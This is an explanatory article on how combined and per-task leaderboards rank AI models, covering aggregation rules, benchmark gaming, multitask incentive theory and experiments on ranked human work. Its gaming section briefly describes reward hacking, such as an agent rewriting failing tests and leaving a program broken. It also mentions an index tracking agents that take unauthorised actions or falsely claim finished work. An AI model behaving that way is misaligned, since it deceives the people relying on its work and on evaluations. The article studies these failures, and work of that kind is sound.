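# Combined and per-task leaderboards for AI agents, and how ranking design affects the gaming of benchmarks

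## What do combined and per-task leaderboards rank?

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by how well they perform. Most entries are large language models, which are programs that can answer questions and write code. A model that uses tools to carry out work over many steps is called an AI agent. Some leaderboards score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a marking scheme. Others collect votes from people who compare two anonymous answers to the same request. Model developers and people who need to choose a model follow these tables closely.

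Almost every leaderboard covers more than one kind of task, so its organiser has to decide whether to publish a combined ranking, separate rankings for each kind of task, or both. That decision can affect what developers work on, because improving at something that doesn't count towards a ranking won't raise their position.

A high rank is valuable mainly because people pick models from the top of the list. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) describes how a high rank brings a model visibility and credibility, and then users. Its example of how fast a prominent model can spread is Dolphin, which had no institution behind it and reached nearly 1.5 million downloads in May 2025. The paper does not separate the effect of rank from other causes of popularity, so the figure is only suggestive. LMArena, the company behind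 the best-known voting leaderboard, was valued at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), but that is the value of the company, not of a high rank on its leaderboard.

### Three designs

A combined ranking, also called a shared leaderboard, uses a formula called an aggregation rule to turn competitors' results on several tasks into one order. Per-task rankings rank competitors separately on each task, so each task can have a different leader and there is no overall winner.

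An organiser can also leave out tasks that matter to users or society (unmeasured tasks). This partial coverage can occur with one table or ten, and every real leaderboard has some of it because nobody can test everything.

The tests that count toward a combined ranking can also change. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, computes an Intelligence Index that in version 4.0 was the average of scores on 10 benchmarks. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that this version replaced three widely used tests that the top models had largely mastered. After that, better results on those three tests no longer improved a developer's place in the index.

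### Four aggregation rules

Suppose three models sit three tests, each marked out of 100. The last four columns apply four common rules to the same nine scores.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean score | Mean rank | Win rate | Bradley-Terry rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 40 | 40 | 56.7 | 2.33 | 33% | 0 |
| Y | 50 | 55 | 55 | 53.3 | 1.67 | 67% | 163 |
| Z | 48 | 50 | 60 | 52.7 | 2.00 | 50% | 81 |

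Each model tops one task, so per-task rankings would have three different leaders. A combined ranking would have one leader, which here depends on the rule for combining the task results.

Write $s_{ik}$ for the score of model $i$ on task $k$, with $K$ tasks and $N$ models. The mean score adds up a model's scores and divides by the number of tasks:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} s_{ik}$$

X wins on this rule, with 56.7, because its 90 on task 1 outweighs two poor results.

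For the mean rank, the organiser first orders the models within each task, giving the best model rank 1, and then averages those positions. If $r_{ik}$ is the rank of model $i$ on task $k$,

$$R_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} r_{ik}$$

and the lowest value wins. Y places second, first and second, for a mean of 1.67. X, the leader on mean score, comes last.

The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. Each model in the example meets two rivals on three tasks, which makes six comparisons:

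$$W_i = \frac{\text{comparisons that } i \text{ wins}}{\text{comparisons that } i \text{ enters}}$$

Y wins four of its six, Z three and X two.

A Bradley-Terry rating is a single strength number per model, fitted so that rating differences predict who wins head-to-head comparisons. Every model gets a positive strength $\gamma$, and the fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the observed wins most likely under

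$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

Leaderboards often convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, $400 \log_{10}\gamma$. A 400-point lead on this scale means ten-to-one odds of winning. If X is set at 0, Z's fitted rating is 81 and Y's is 163. Y beat each of its rivals on two tasks out of three, but the fitted ratings imply that Y beats X 72% of the time and Z only 61%, because one number per model cannot reproduce every pairwise result.

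Three of the four rules favour Y, but those three are hardly independent. When every model meets every other on every task and there are no ties, the win rate equals $(N - R_i)/(N - 1)$, so it gives the same order as the mean rank. The Bradley-Terry order also follows the number of wins when all pairs meet equally often. Only the mean score takes the size of a lead into account. X could drop from 90 to 51 on task 1 without changing its mean rank, but its mean score would fall behind Y's once it dropped below 80. X could also rise from 40 to 49 on task 2 without improving its mean rank, because it would still trail Z's 50.

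A ranking that takes the size of a lead into account also depends on the units in which each task is scored. If the organiser marked task 1 out of 50 and halved everyone's score there, Y would lead on mean score with 45.0 against 41.7 for X, although no agent's ability would have changed.

Bradley-Terry ratings are worth the extra complexity when the comparisons are uneven. In a large field, most models don't face the same opponents equally often, so a plain win rate overstates the strength of models that faced weak opponents. Bradley-Terry ratings account for the strength of each model's opponents.

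All of these rules also contain weights, even if the weights are equal. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, make them explicit in a weighted win rate:

$$W_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_{k} w_k\, P(i \text{ beats } j \text{ on task } k)$$

The weights $w_k$ are non-negative and sum to one. All three designs fit this formula. A combined ranking spreads the weight over several tasks, a per-task ranking puts all of it on one, and an unmeasured task has a weight of zero. Dropping task 3 from the example, which sets its weight to zero, moves Z from second place to last place on mean rank, because its result of 60, the best on that task, no longer counts.

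A combined ranking can hide disagreement among users as well as differences among tasks. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* gives an example with six models, a to f, and two hypothetical populations of voters. In the first, 60% of voters rank the models from a down to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, preferences are more mixed, and every voter's favourite is a, b or c. Both populations produce the same head-to-head results, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order for both, with a first and f last. The top three models include every voter's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40% of voters like least.

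### Leaderboards that publish both

A leaderboard can publish both a combined ranking and separate rankings by task. LMArena, now called Arena, publishes an overall ranking and many narrower ones. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the original method: a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes for one and only then learns which models wrote them. Bradley-Terry methods turn the votes into a ranking. On 22 November 2026, Arena's overall text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first both overall and in the category for software and IT services, but the order below it differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 5th overall and 9th in software, while the older Claude Opus 4.7, in its "High" setting, was 10th overall and 5th in software.

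Those two models were six rating points apart in each table, so noise may explain part of the swap. For this reason, Arena shows a "rank spread" beside each position, which gives the best and worst rank that the statistical uncertainty allows.

Differences between kinds of work can be much larger than that. Claude Fable 5.2 was 8th in the overall text ranking and outside the top 15 in the software category. But it was first by 107 points in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks AI agents on real coding sessions, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 led there on the narrower measure of task completion.

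Arena builds its agent rankings differently from its text rankings. At the launch in June 2026, Arena averaged five separate leaderboards to produce the overall agent ranking. Each covered a different signal, such as whether users marked a task as a success or how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command. The signals missed some abilities. The recovery measure included only sessions in which something had gone wrong, so an agent that never made a command-line error got no credit for avoiding them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a correction on 12 October. Four days earlier, Arena had added an Alignment Index, which ranks agents on failures such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished work.

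The Unified Leaderboard, from Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle, does something similar for games. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) fitted one Bradley-Terry rating per model across ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a word-association game, and kept a separate leaderboard for each game. The 39 models played 147,015 episodes. Poker accounted for about 20% of these and chess for 6%, so pooling the raw results would have weighted the overall order towards poker. The team therefore divided the weight of each result by the number of results in that game, so that every game counts equally. Arena's documentation mentions no such adjustment between subjects for its overall text ranking. About a third of its votes fall in the software category, so the mix of questions users ask probably affects the order considerably.

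The single game rating doesn't show which games an agent plays well. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal ratings, 247.0 and 243.3. But Opus 5 beat Sol in every combinatorial board game except chess, while Sol won at poker, by 118 to 82, and at bargaining. The overall table would be of little help to someone choosing an agent for negotiation.

The choice of aggregation rule mattered less here than in the example of X, Y and Z. Plomecka and colleagues recomputed the ranking under six alternative rules, and at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five each time. The agreement they report implies that roughly 96% or 97% of all pairs of models stayed in the same order. Different rules tend to produce different rankings when the field includes models like X, which has one brilliant result and two bad ones. Such models are less common in a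 field where the strong models are strong at most games. How common they are elsewhere would have to be measured.

Leaderboards have no standard design. In 2025, Suri and colleagues compared 24 leaderboards for generative models, of which 15 scored models on benchmarks and nine relied on votes. Of the 24, 17 made their evaluation data public and 13 let outsiders submit models. The comparison doesn't cover how each leaderboard combines its tasks, so we can't tell from it what share publish a combined ranking, per-task rankings or both.

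A per-task ranking also aggregates results, because a "task" such as coding is a bundle of problems. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which AI agents repair real software, has 500 problems from several code repositories, and its score gives each problem equal weight. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, points out that giving each repository equal weight would measure something different. Two of the top entries solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the problems, a difference of two problems. Huang could establish a stable winner in only five of the 45 possible pairs in the top ten. For 39 pairs, the data were too imprecise or the gap was under two percentage points. Splitting a combined table into per-task tables does not make close entries easier to rank, and can make it harder, because each table then rests on fewer results.

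### Four kinds of gaming

Gaming means raising a score or rank without a matching gain in the ability it is meant to measure. Developers can sometimes do this by exploiting the rule that combines task scores, but four other methods work even on a single task.

Contamination happens when test items get into a model's training data, deliberately or by accident, so that the model can recall answers instead of working them out. It is hard to rule out when test data is public, as it was for ten of the 15 benchmark leaderboards in the comparison by Suri and colleagues. Voting leaderboards are much less exposed because people usually write new questions for them.

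Training on the test task is subtler. The developer trains the model on the same type of question or the same answer format, but not on the test items themselves. The model does improve, though often at something narrower than the ability the benchmark is named after.

In selective entry, a developer tests several variants of a model, such as checkpoints from one training run or differently tuned copies, and enters or publishes only the one with the best score. Part of that variant's lead is due to luck.

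In reward hacking, the AI agent under test gets a high score in a way the benchmark's designers did not intend. The agent's developer may neither want this nor know about it. For example, an agent told to make a failing program pass its tests might rewrite the tests and leave the program broken.

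## Why does measuring some tasks draw effort from the rest?

A ranking can change what developers work on even if nobody games it. A developer that spends staff time, money and computing power on improving at the ranked tasks may have less left for unranked ones. Economists have used a model of how employers pay workers to work out when this happens.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills covered by the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well. In the paper's model, the critics can be right even if the test measures basic skills accurately.

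### The multitask model

A worker divides effort among several tasks. Effort $a_i$ on task $i$ produces a result there, and the whole set of efforts costs the worker $C(a)$. The employer can measure the results on some tasks, usually with some error, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate $p_i$ for each unit of measured result on task $i$. The worker then chooses the efforts that give the highest pay after subtracting their cost. If every task gets some effort, that choice satisfies

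$$p_i = \frac{\partial C}{\partial a_i} \quad \text{for every task } i$$

The worker keeps adding effort to a task until the extra pay no longer makes up for the extra effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like to do a certain amount of work for its own sake, so tasks without a bonus can still get some attention.

When the employer raises the rate on task 1, the effect on task 2 depends on whether the tasks are substitutes or complements for the worker. They are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder for the worker, and complements if it makes it easier. Two results may be worth far more to the employer together than apart, but that alone doesn't change how the worker responds to a given set of rates.

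On a leaderboard, developers compete for the attention and customers that a higher rank brings. The organiser influences the reward for effort on each task by deciding which tasks count and how much.

### A two-task example

Suppose that a competitor's costs are

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a_1^2 + a_2^2 + 2\gamma a_1 a_2\right)$$

and that one unit of effort produces one unit of result. The number $\gamma$ sets the relation between the tasks: they are substitutes if it is positive and complements if it is negative. The condition above becomes $a_1 + \gamma a_2 = p_1$ and $a_2 + \gamma a_1 = p_2$, which gives

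$$a_1 = \frac{p_1 - \gamma p_2}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{p_2 - \gamma p_1}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Even without a ranking, the competitor values each unit of result on either task at 1, perhaps because customers notice good work. An organiser then publishes a ranking that covers only task 1 and adds 0.5 to the value of each unit of result there, so $p_1$ rises to 1.5 and $p_2$ stays at 1.

| Relation between the tasks | $\gamma$ | Effort without a ranking (task 1, task 2) | Effort with task 1 ranked (task 1, task 2) |
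|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 0.67, 0.67 | 1.33, 0.33 |
| Independent | 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.50, 1.00 |
| Complements | −0.5 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.67, 2.33 |

When the tasks are substitutes, the competitor halves its effort on task 2, the unranked task, because the extra work on task 1 makes each unit of work on task 2 harder. Task 2 is still worth exactly as much to the competitor as before. If the ranking added 1 instead of 0.5, effort on task 2 would fall to zero. When the tasks are complements, the competitor puts more effort into task 2, because working on task 1 makes it easier.

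A ranking can raise total results even when it leads a competitor to neglect one task. In the substitutes case, the total rises from 1.33 to 1.67. Whether the ranking is harmful therefore depends on how much other people valued the work the competitor dropped.

### How strong should the reward be?

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward for a measured task when the employer can't measure the other one. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be what a unit of result on each task is worth to people other than the competitor. If measurement on task 1 is exact, their formula gives a best bonus in the two-task example of

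$$b^* = B_1 - \gamma B_2$$

If both tasks are worth 1 to other people, the best bonus is 0.5 for the substitutes and 1.5 for the complements. So the ranking in the table was the best possible in the substitutes case, even though it halved the effort on task 2. With substitutes, the best bonus falls to zero if the unmeasured task is worth 2. Above 2 it is negative, so the organiser should penalise good results on task 1. If the competitor dislikes risk, measurement error on task 1 moves the best bonus closer to zero.

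The extreme case is $\gamma = 1$, where only total effort affects the cost. The competitor then puts all its effort into whichever task is rewarded more, however small the difference. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finished on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without any of that care, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality. This holds only if the contractor will do some careful work for a fixed fee.

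Their other remedy is to split the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest for steadier pay. They note that this isn't always possible, since a factory worker can always work faster by letting quality slip. A developer can assign different abilities to different teams, but if those abilities all have to go into one general-purpose model, the teams still compete for the same training run.

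### Choosing the weights of a benchmark

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI benchmarks. Most benchmarks give all their test items equal weight. The paper derives the weights that would do the most good once developers have adjusted their work to those weights.

A developer chooses a list of efforts $a$, which stand for activities such as pretraining (learning from huge amounts of text), supervised fine-tuning (learning from example answers) and reinforcement learning (trial and error, with rewards for good results). These efforts produce a list of results $y$ on the test items:

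$$y = Aa + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

The matrix $A$ holds the effect of each activity on each item, and $\Sigma$ describes the random variation in results. Effort costs $\tfrac{1}{2}a^\top C a$. The benchmark's designer publishes the score $v^\top y$, where $v$ is the list of weights. The developer dislikes risk to a degree $r$, so it maximises its expected score minus its costs and a penalty for uncertainty:

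$$v^\top A a - \tfrac{1}{2}a^\top C a - \tfrac{r}{2}v^\top \Sigma v$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives the developer's response, $a^* = C^{-1}A^\top v$. The expected results are $Mv$, where $M = AC^{-1}A^\top$, and the effort cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}v^\top M v$.

If society values the results at $w$, the designer should maximise the value of the expected results after subtracting the developer's costs and its burden of risk:

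$$W(v) = w^\top M v - \tfrac{1}{2}v^\top M v - \tfrac{r}{2}v^\top \Sigma v$$

The derivative with respect to $v$ is zero when $Mw = (M + r\Sigma)v$, so the best weights are

$$v^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1} M w$$

The three ingredients are welfare ($w$), improvability ($M$) and noise ($\Sigma$). They are easiest to see with a single item, whose improvability is $x$ and whose noise is $s$:

$$v^* = w\,\frac{x}{x + rs}$$

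If $x$ equals $rs$, the item's weight should be half its social value, and if $x$ is three times $rs$, it should be three quarters. Without noise, the weight should equal the social value, however hard the item is to improve. A hard item should get less weight only when its score is also noisy, because the developer then bears risk for very little progress.

With several items, $M$ also shows how a bonus on one item changes the results on the others. In the two-task example with substitutes, the entry that links the tasks is −0.67, so a bonus of 0.5 on task 1 lowers the result on task 2 by 0.33, as in the table. With complements, the entry is +0.67, so the same bonus raises the result on task 2. An unmeasured task behaves like an item with infinite noise, so the formula gives it no weight, and the weight on task 1 then follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's rule.

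Leaderboards usually reward rank more than points, so Haupt and colleagues also analyse a contest between two identical developers. The one with the higher score gets a prize $H$ and the other gets $L$. If the designer scales the weights so that the random part of each score has a variance of 1, each developer's effort is

$$a^* = \frac{H - L}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\; C^{-1}A^\top v$$

A bigger gap between the prizes raises all efforts in the same proportion, and developers still divide their effort according to the weights. This holds only if the developers are evenly matched and luck matters enough for such an equilibrium to exist. Both developers spend effort but only the winner's model is used, so some of that effort is wasted.

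### An audit of benchmark items

The same paper estimates the three ingredients for the items in OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests covering general knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

For welfare, the team used a survey in which 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over particular tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, matched each test item to the most closely related work activities. To measure improvability, the team tested versions of a 4-billion-parameter model given different amounts of each kind of training, and converted the gains into dollars. For noise, it compared eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in random seed.

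Few items were closely related to work that workers want AI to improve. Activities in which workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as a helper accounted for 6% of the matches when the judge assumed that AI would do the whole job. Activities in which workers want little or no AI accounted for 27% to 29%. The welfare comparison included 52 mathematics items out of 317, and each did worse than at least one general-knowledge item on the two welfare measures taken together.

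The cheapest way to improve an item was supervised fine-tuning for 50% of items, reinforcement learning for 35% and pretraining for 14%. Items in the fine-tuning group cost a median of $8,500 per full unit of improvement, compared with $250,000 in the pretraining group. Haupt and colleagues infer that equal weights would steer developers towards items they can improve by fine-tuning. This follows from the model, but the audit contains no data on what any developer did.

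HellaSwag, in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, was among the noisiest benchmarks. Even when adjusted for difficulty, its results varied about three times as much between training runs as those of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

These rankings are fragile. One HellaSwag item ranked 1,489th for improvability, with an uncertainty interval from 194th to 13,373rd. When the team replaced the judge with GPT-5.2, the new welfare rankings correlated with the old ones at only 0.67 and 0.50. The result on mathematics held up when two people labelled 28 items by hand, but it depends on defining welfare by workers' wishes alone. Students, scientists and consumers may well want better mathematics. The models were also very small by 2026 standards, and costs and noise could be quite different in large ones.

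The audit estimates how easily developers can improve each item but not how work on one item affects another. It therefore doesn't show whether work on some items leads developers to neglect others, and it doesn't produce the full matrix $M$ or the optimal weights. Its improvability estimates also exclude items whose scores fell as training increased, which is where substitution would show up.

### Does general ability lift every task?

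Unmeasured tasks may suffer little. If language models have something like general ability, work on the ranked tasks improves the others too, as in the complements case.

Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. In *benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both put models in the same order. The median is 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks and found that a single dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores.

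But newer models tend to be better at everything, which would produce this pattern even if each improvement took separate work. In Zhu's data, a model's release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for release date reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Three factors also predicted scores on a left-out benchmark slightly better than one did, though only with the linear methods that fitted best.

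Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI's data contain a smaller second dimension that separates models good at agentic tasks from those good at vision and mathematics. Several of Anthropic's Claude models are at the agentic end, which matches the company's focus on coding. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world.

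In the two-task model, an agent can score high on both tasks because both are highly rewarded. Finding out whether tasks are complements requires training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another.

Two such experiments come from Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the results. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an open model on 1,700 coding tasks by reinforcement learning. Its scores rose on all six outside coding benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The largest gain was on a benchmark of only 20 tasks, where the model went from one success to five. On the newly solved tasks, the trained model was better at meeting every stated requirement and at not breaking features that already worked. Those habits are useful across much of software engineering. The team tested only coding,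 so it would not have noticed a loss in another field.

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports gains between less similar kinds of tasks. The team trained a different model on 363 office tasks, such as work with spreadsheets and calendars. None involved software engineering, but the model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose by 5.8 points, and the share of coding attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled. The team suggests that the model learned to keep track of goals and check its work from the long office tasks, but the experiment didn't isolate that cause.

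Results from training on mathematics are less encouraging. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not transferred their gains to other fields. They then trained the same 14-billion-parameter base model in different ways, using only mathematics questions. The table gives average scores over four tests in each group.

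| Group of tests | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both nearly doubled the mathematics score. But supervised fine-tuning, here on worked solutions from a larger model, more than halved the score on tasks such as conversation and following instructions, while reinforcement learning raised it. Mathematics and conversation were therefore substitutes under supervised fine-tuning and complements under reinforcement learning. A developer seeking a quick gain on a mathematics ranking could do a lot of damage elsewhere or none, depending on the method. More than half the conversational gain from reinforcement learning came from a single test on which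 the base model had scored 10%, so the average may overstate the benefit.

Gains from reinforcement learning don't always transfer well to other tasks. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that training on mathematics helped models on other mathematics tests but did not readily carry over to code, science or logic. The largest models tested got worse at a logic puzzle as training went on.

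*Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) found that, with robots, practice on one benchmark barely helped or harmed performance on two others. An AI system built up a library of lessons from the first benchmark, either with or without seeing the scoring criteria. On one of the new benchmarks, it completed 48 and 46 of 60 attempts with the two libraries, against 45 with none. On the other, it completed 24 of 100 with each library, against 22 with none. Seeing the criteria had helped on the original tasks, but not on the new benchmarks. When practice has such narrow effects, a model's score partly reflects how much practice it has had. This is one reason for evaluators to give every model the same practice before testing it.

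Transfer inside a model is only half of the matter, because developers also have limited budgets. The matrix $A$ in Haupt and colleagues' model makes it possible to put the two together. Take the two-task example with substitutes again, and let each unit of effort on one task also produce $\tau$ units of result on the other. The ranking that adds 0.5 to task 1 then changes the result on task 2 by

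$$\Delta y_2 = \frac{1}{4}\left[\frac{(1+\tau)^2}{1+\gamma} - \frac{(1-\tau)^2}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ and no transfer, task 2 loses 0.33, as before. It loses 0.20 if $\tau$ is 0.1, breaks even if $\tau$ is about 0.27, and gains 0.25 if $\tau$ is 0.5. A small amount of positive transfer therefore doesn't make up for the effort the developer moves away from an unmeasured task. The training experiments above don't show whether real unmeasured tasks gain or lose overall, because each one examines a model, not how a developer divides its budget. Tasks close to the ranked ones, such as a new kind of coding problem for a developer that competes on coding, are the most likely to gain.

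Writing style seems to have lost effort to other tasks at least once. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered complaints that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than the older GPT-4.5. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes users who found its prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read". Altman said that the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another", a remark Futurism's *Regression to Mean* also reports. This is substitution caused by a limited budget, much as in the model. But Altman didn't mention rankings, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to favour coding anyway. Experiments on people can separate these two causes, because the experimenter decides which work counts.

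## How do people respond when only some of their work is ranked?

In an experiment reported in *Monetary and social incentives in multi-tasking*, Stefan, Huber and colleagues (2023) came close to directly testing how a ranking affects unranked work. They had 286 finance professionals, such as fund managers, private bankers and traders, divide their effort between two tasks, and ranked them on only one. They recruited from finance because rankings and competition are common in that industry.

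### Puzzles for pay or for charity

Participants solved intelligence-test puzzles by finding the missing piece of a geometric pattern. Before seeing each puzzle, they chose whether to solve it for charity or for themselves. A correct answer for charity earned UNICEF €10 for measles vaccine. A correct answer for themselves earned them €5, €10 or €15, depending on their randomly assigned group. Both tasks required the same skill and differed only in who benefited.

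Participants played four two-minute rounds, one pair with a ranking and one pair without, in random order. After each ranked round, they saw how they ranked against 12 people who had taken the test earlier. The ranking counted only puzzles solved for pay. Nobody else saw a participant's rank, and no money depended on it.

The 12 earlier players could solve puzzles only for pay, so their scores were hard to match for anyone who also solved some for charity. Because of ties, five or more correct answers for pay meant first place, four meant second, three seventh, two ninth, and one or none twelfth. Someone who solved every puzzle for UNICEF therefore came twelfth, however good they were at puzzles.

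The model behind the experiment resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's. People like earning money and also care about the charity, and a ranking changes the benefit of the ranked task. In simplified form, one more puzzle solved for pay is worth

$$p + \Delta U$$

where $p$ is the pay and $\Delta U$ is the change in how people feel about their rank. A positive $\Delta U$ works like a raise and a negative one like a pay cut.

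Stefan and colleagues expected $\Delta U$ to depend on earlier ranks if people try to balance a wish to do well with a wish to do good. After a bad rank, the wish to do well is unsatisfied, so people should solve more puzzles for pay. After a good rank, they can be more generous, and a second good rank might even suggest that they are selfish. Leaders would do less ranked work than they would without a ranking only if $\Delta U$ is negative. If a second good rank were less satisfying than the first but still satisfying, the ranking would still draw leaders towards the ranked task, only more weakly.

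### What the ranking changed

On average, the ranking changed very little. People solved 0.16 fewer puzzles in the two ranked rounds than in the two unranked ones, and the share they solved for themselves was 2.7 percentage points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

But people with good and bad ranks moved in opposite directions. The table shows the relative change in the share of puzzles solved for pay from the first round of a pair to the second, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 10%. The figures come from a regression that adjusts for pay, age, gender and attitudes. The baseline is people who did well in a first round without a ranking.

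| First-round result on puzzles for pay | Change without a ranking | Change with a ranking | Effect of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more correct (1st or 2nd place) | 0 (baseline) | −8.2% | −8.2 points |
| Three or fewer correct (7th place or lower) | +16.4% | +22.5% | +6.1 points |
| Gap between the two groups | 16.4 points | 30.7 points | 14.3 points |

Some of the gap has nothing to do with rank. People who solve few puzzles for themselves in one round tend to solve more in the next, if only because an unusually low result rarely repeats. This change was nearly twice as large when people saw their rank as in the rounds without a ranking. Those who were behind gave up some charity work to catch up, while those who were ahead did more charity work.

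The 14.3-point widening of the gap is statistically significant, but the leaders' 8.2-point drop by itself is not. The evidence that the ranking widened the gap between the two groups is therefore stronger than the evidence of a change in either group by itself.

The effect also comes from a small number of people. In each pair of rounds, roughly 40% of participants solved all their puzzles for themselves and 30% solved all of them for UNICEF, so almost all the shifting must have come from the rest, about 80 people. Stefan and colleagues did not calculate beforehand how many participants they needed. They warn that the effect may be smaller than they estimated and call for a much larger replication.

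The abstract of an earlier version, *Monetary and Social Incentives in Multi-Tasking* (2020), reports that the ranking made people who were behind work harder in total and people who were ahead work less hard. The 2023 version has the same raw pattern in total effort, but nearly the same pattern appears in the rounds without a ranking. It therefore concludes that the ranking changed how people divided their effort, and finds no effect on total effort. Both versions report the same direction of shift between tasks.

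### Neglected subjects and lost cooperation

School testing offers a larger case with much higher stakes. In 1996–97, Chicago's public schools began attaching serious consequences to pupils' reading and mathematics scores. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that these scores then rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities, but that teachers shifted their effort away from low-stakes subjects such as science and social studies. Younger pupils did no better on a separate state exam without such consequences, and Jacob attributed much of the gain to test-specific skills and to pupils trying harder on the test.

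This is close to what critics of test-based pay feared, and it resembles training on the test task. But the Chicago policy threatened people with penalties, so it can't show what a ranking without penalties would have done.

When only some work is ranked, people may do less of the unranked work that nobody thinks of as a task, such as helping colleagues. Ashraf's *Performance Ranks, Conformity, and Cooperation* describes a long-term experiment at a sweater factory in which some workers learned their productivity rank privately and others had it shown to their coworkers. Private ranks had no effect on productivity, but public ranks lowered it because workers held back to fit in with their friends. Workers also cooperated less once the factory ranked them, since helping a colleague didn't count toward the ranking and could improve a rival's position.

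### Ranking people on several tasks

Neglect can also occur when every task has a ranking. Hannan, McPhee and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Relative Performance Information on Effort Allocation and Performance*, predicted that comparing workers with their peers would make them work harder but also distort how they divide their effort. Eichhorn (2016), in *Relative Performance Information and Financial Incentives in Multidimensional Task Settings*, summarises their finding that people who see a separate ranking for each task may start to concentrate on one task. The employer in the 2012 experiment wanted equal effort on the tasks, so the distortion could cancel some of the benefit of harder work.

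At least one study has tested whether a combined ranking does better by giving some people a combined ranking and others separate ones. Kohler, Mahlendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Social Comparison on Multiple Tasks*, ran a field experiment with employees of a retail chain. According to Ulm University, where two of the researchers worked, it involved 410 employees at the butcher's counters of 42 supermarkets and lasted three months. One group learned how its overall sales compared with those of colleagues. A second group got separate comparisons for meat and for sausage, and a third got both the overall and the separate comparisons.

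Kohler and colleagues found no evidence that replacing the overall comparison with a separate one for each task changed either performance or the division of effort. Giving people both kinds of comparison seemed to reduce performance, especially on the less profitable task, probably because the detailed reports drew attention to how little that task was worth. According to Ulm University, the stronger performers were the ones who realised that they could neglect this task and still do well overall. Their performance on the other task did not improve significantly to compensate.

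Only 30.5% of the employees, about 125 people across three groups, opened their reports. If the reports affected only those who read them, the average effect would be less than a third of the effect on readers, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on readers. Finding no difference between combined and separate rankings is therefore weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter. It also doesn't contradict Hannan and colleagues, because a combined ranking may distort effort too, and the supermarket experiment had no group without any comparison. Both tasks counted in all three versions, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens to work that no ranking covers.

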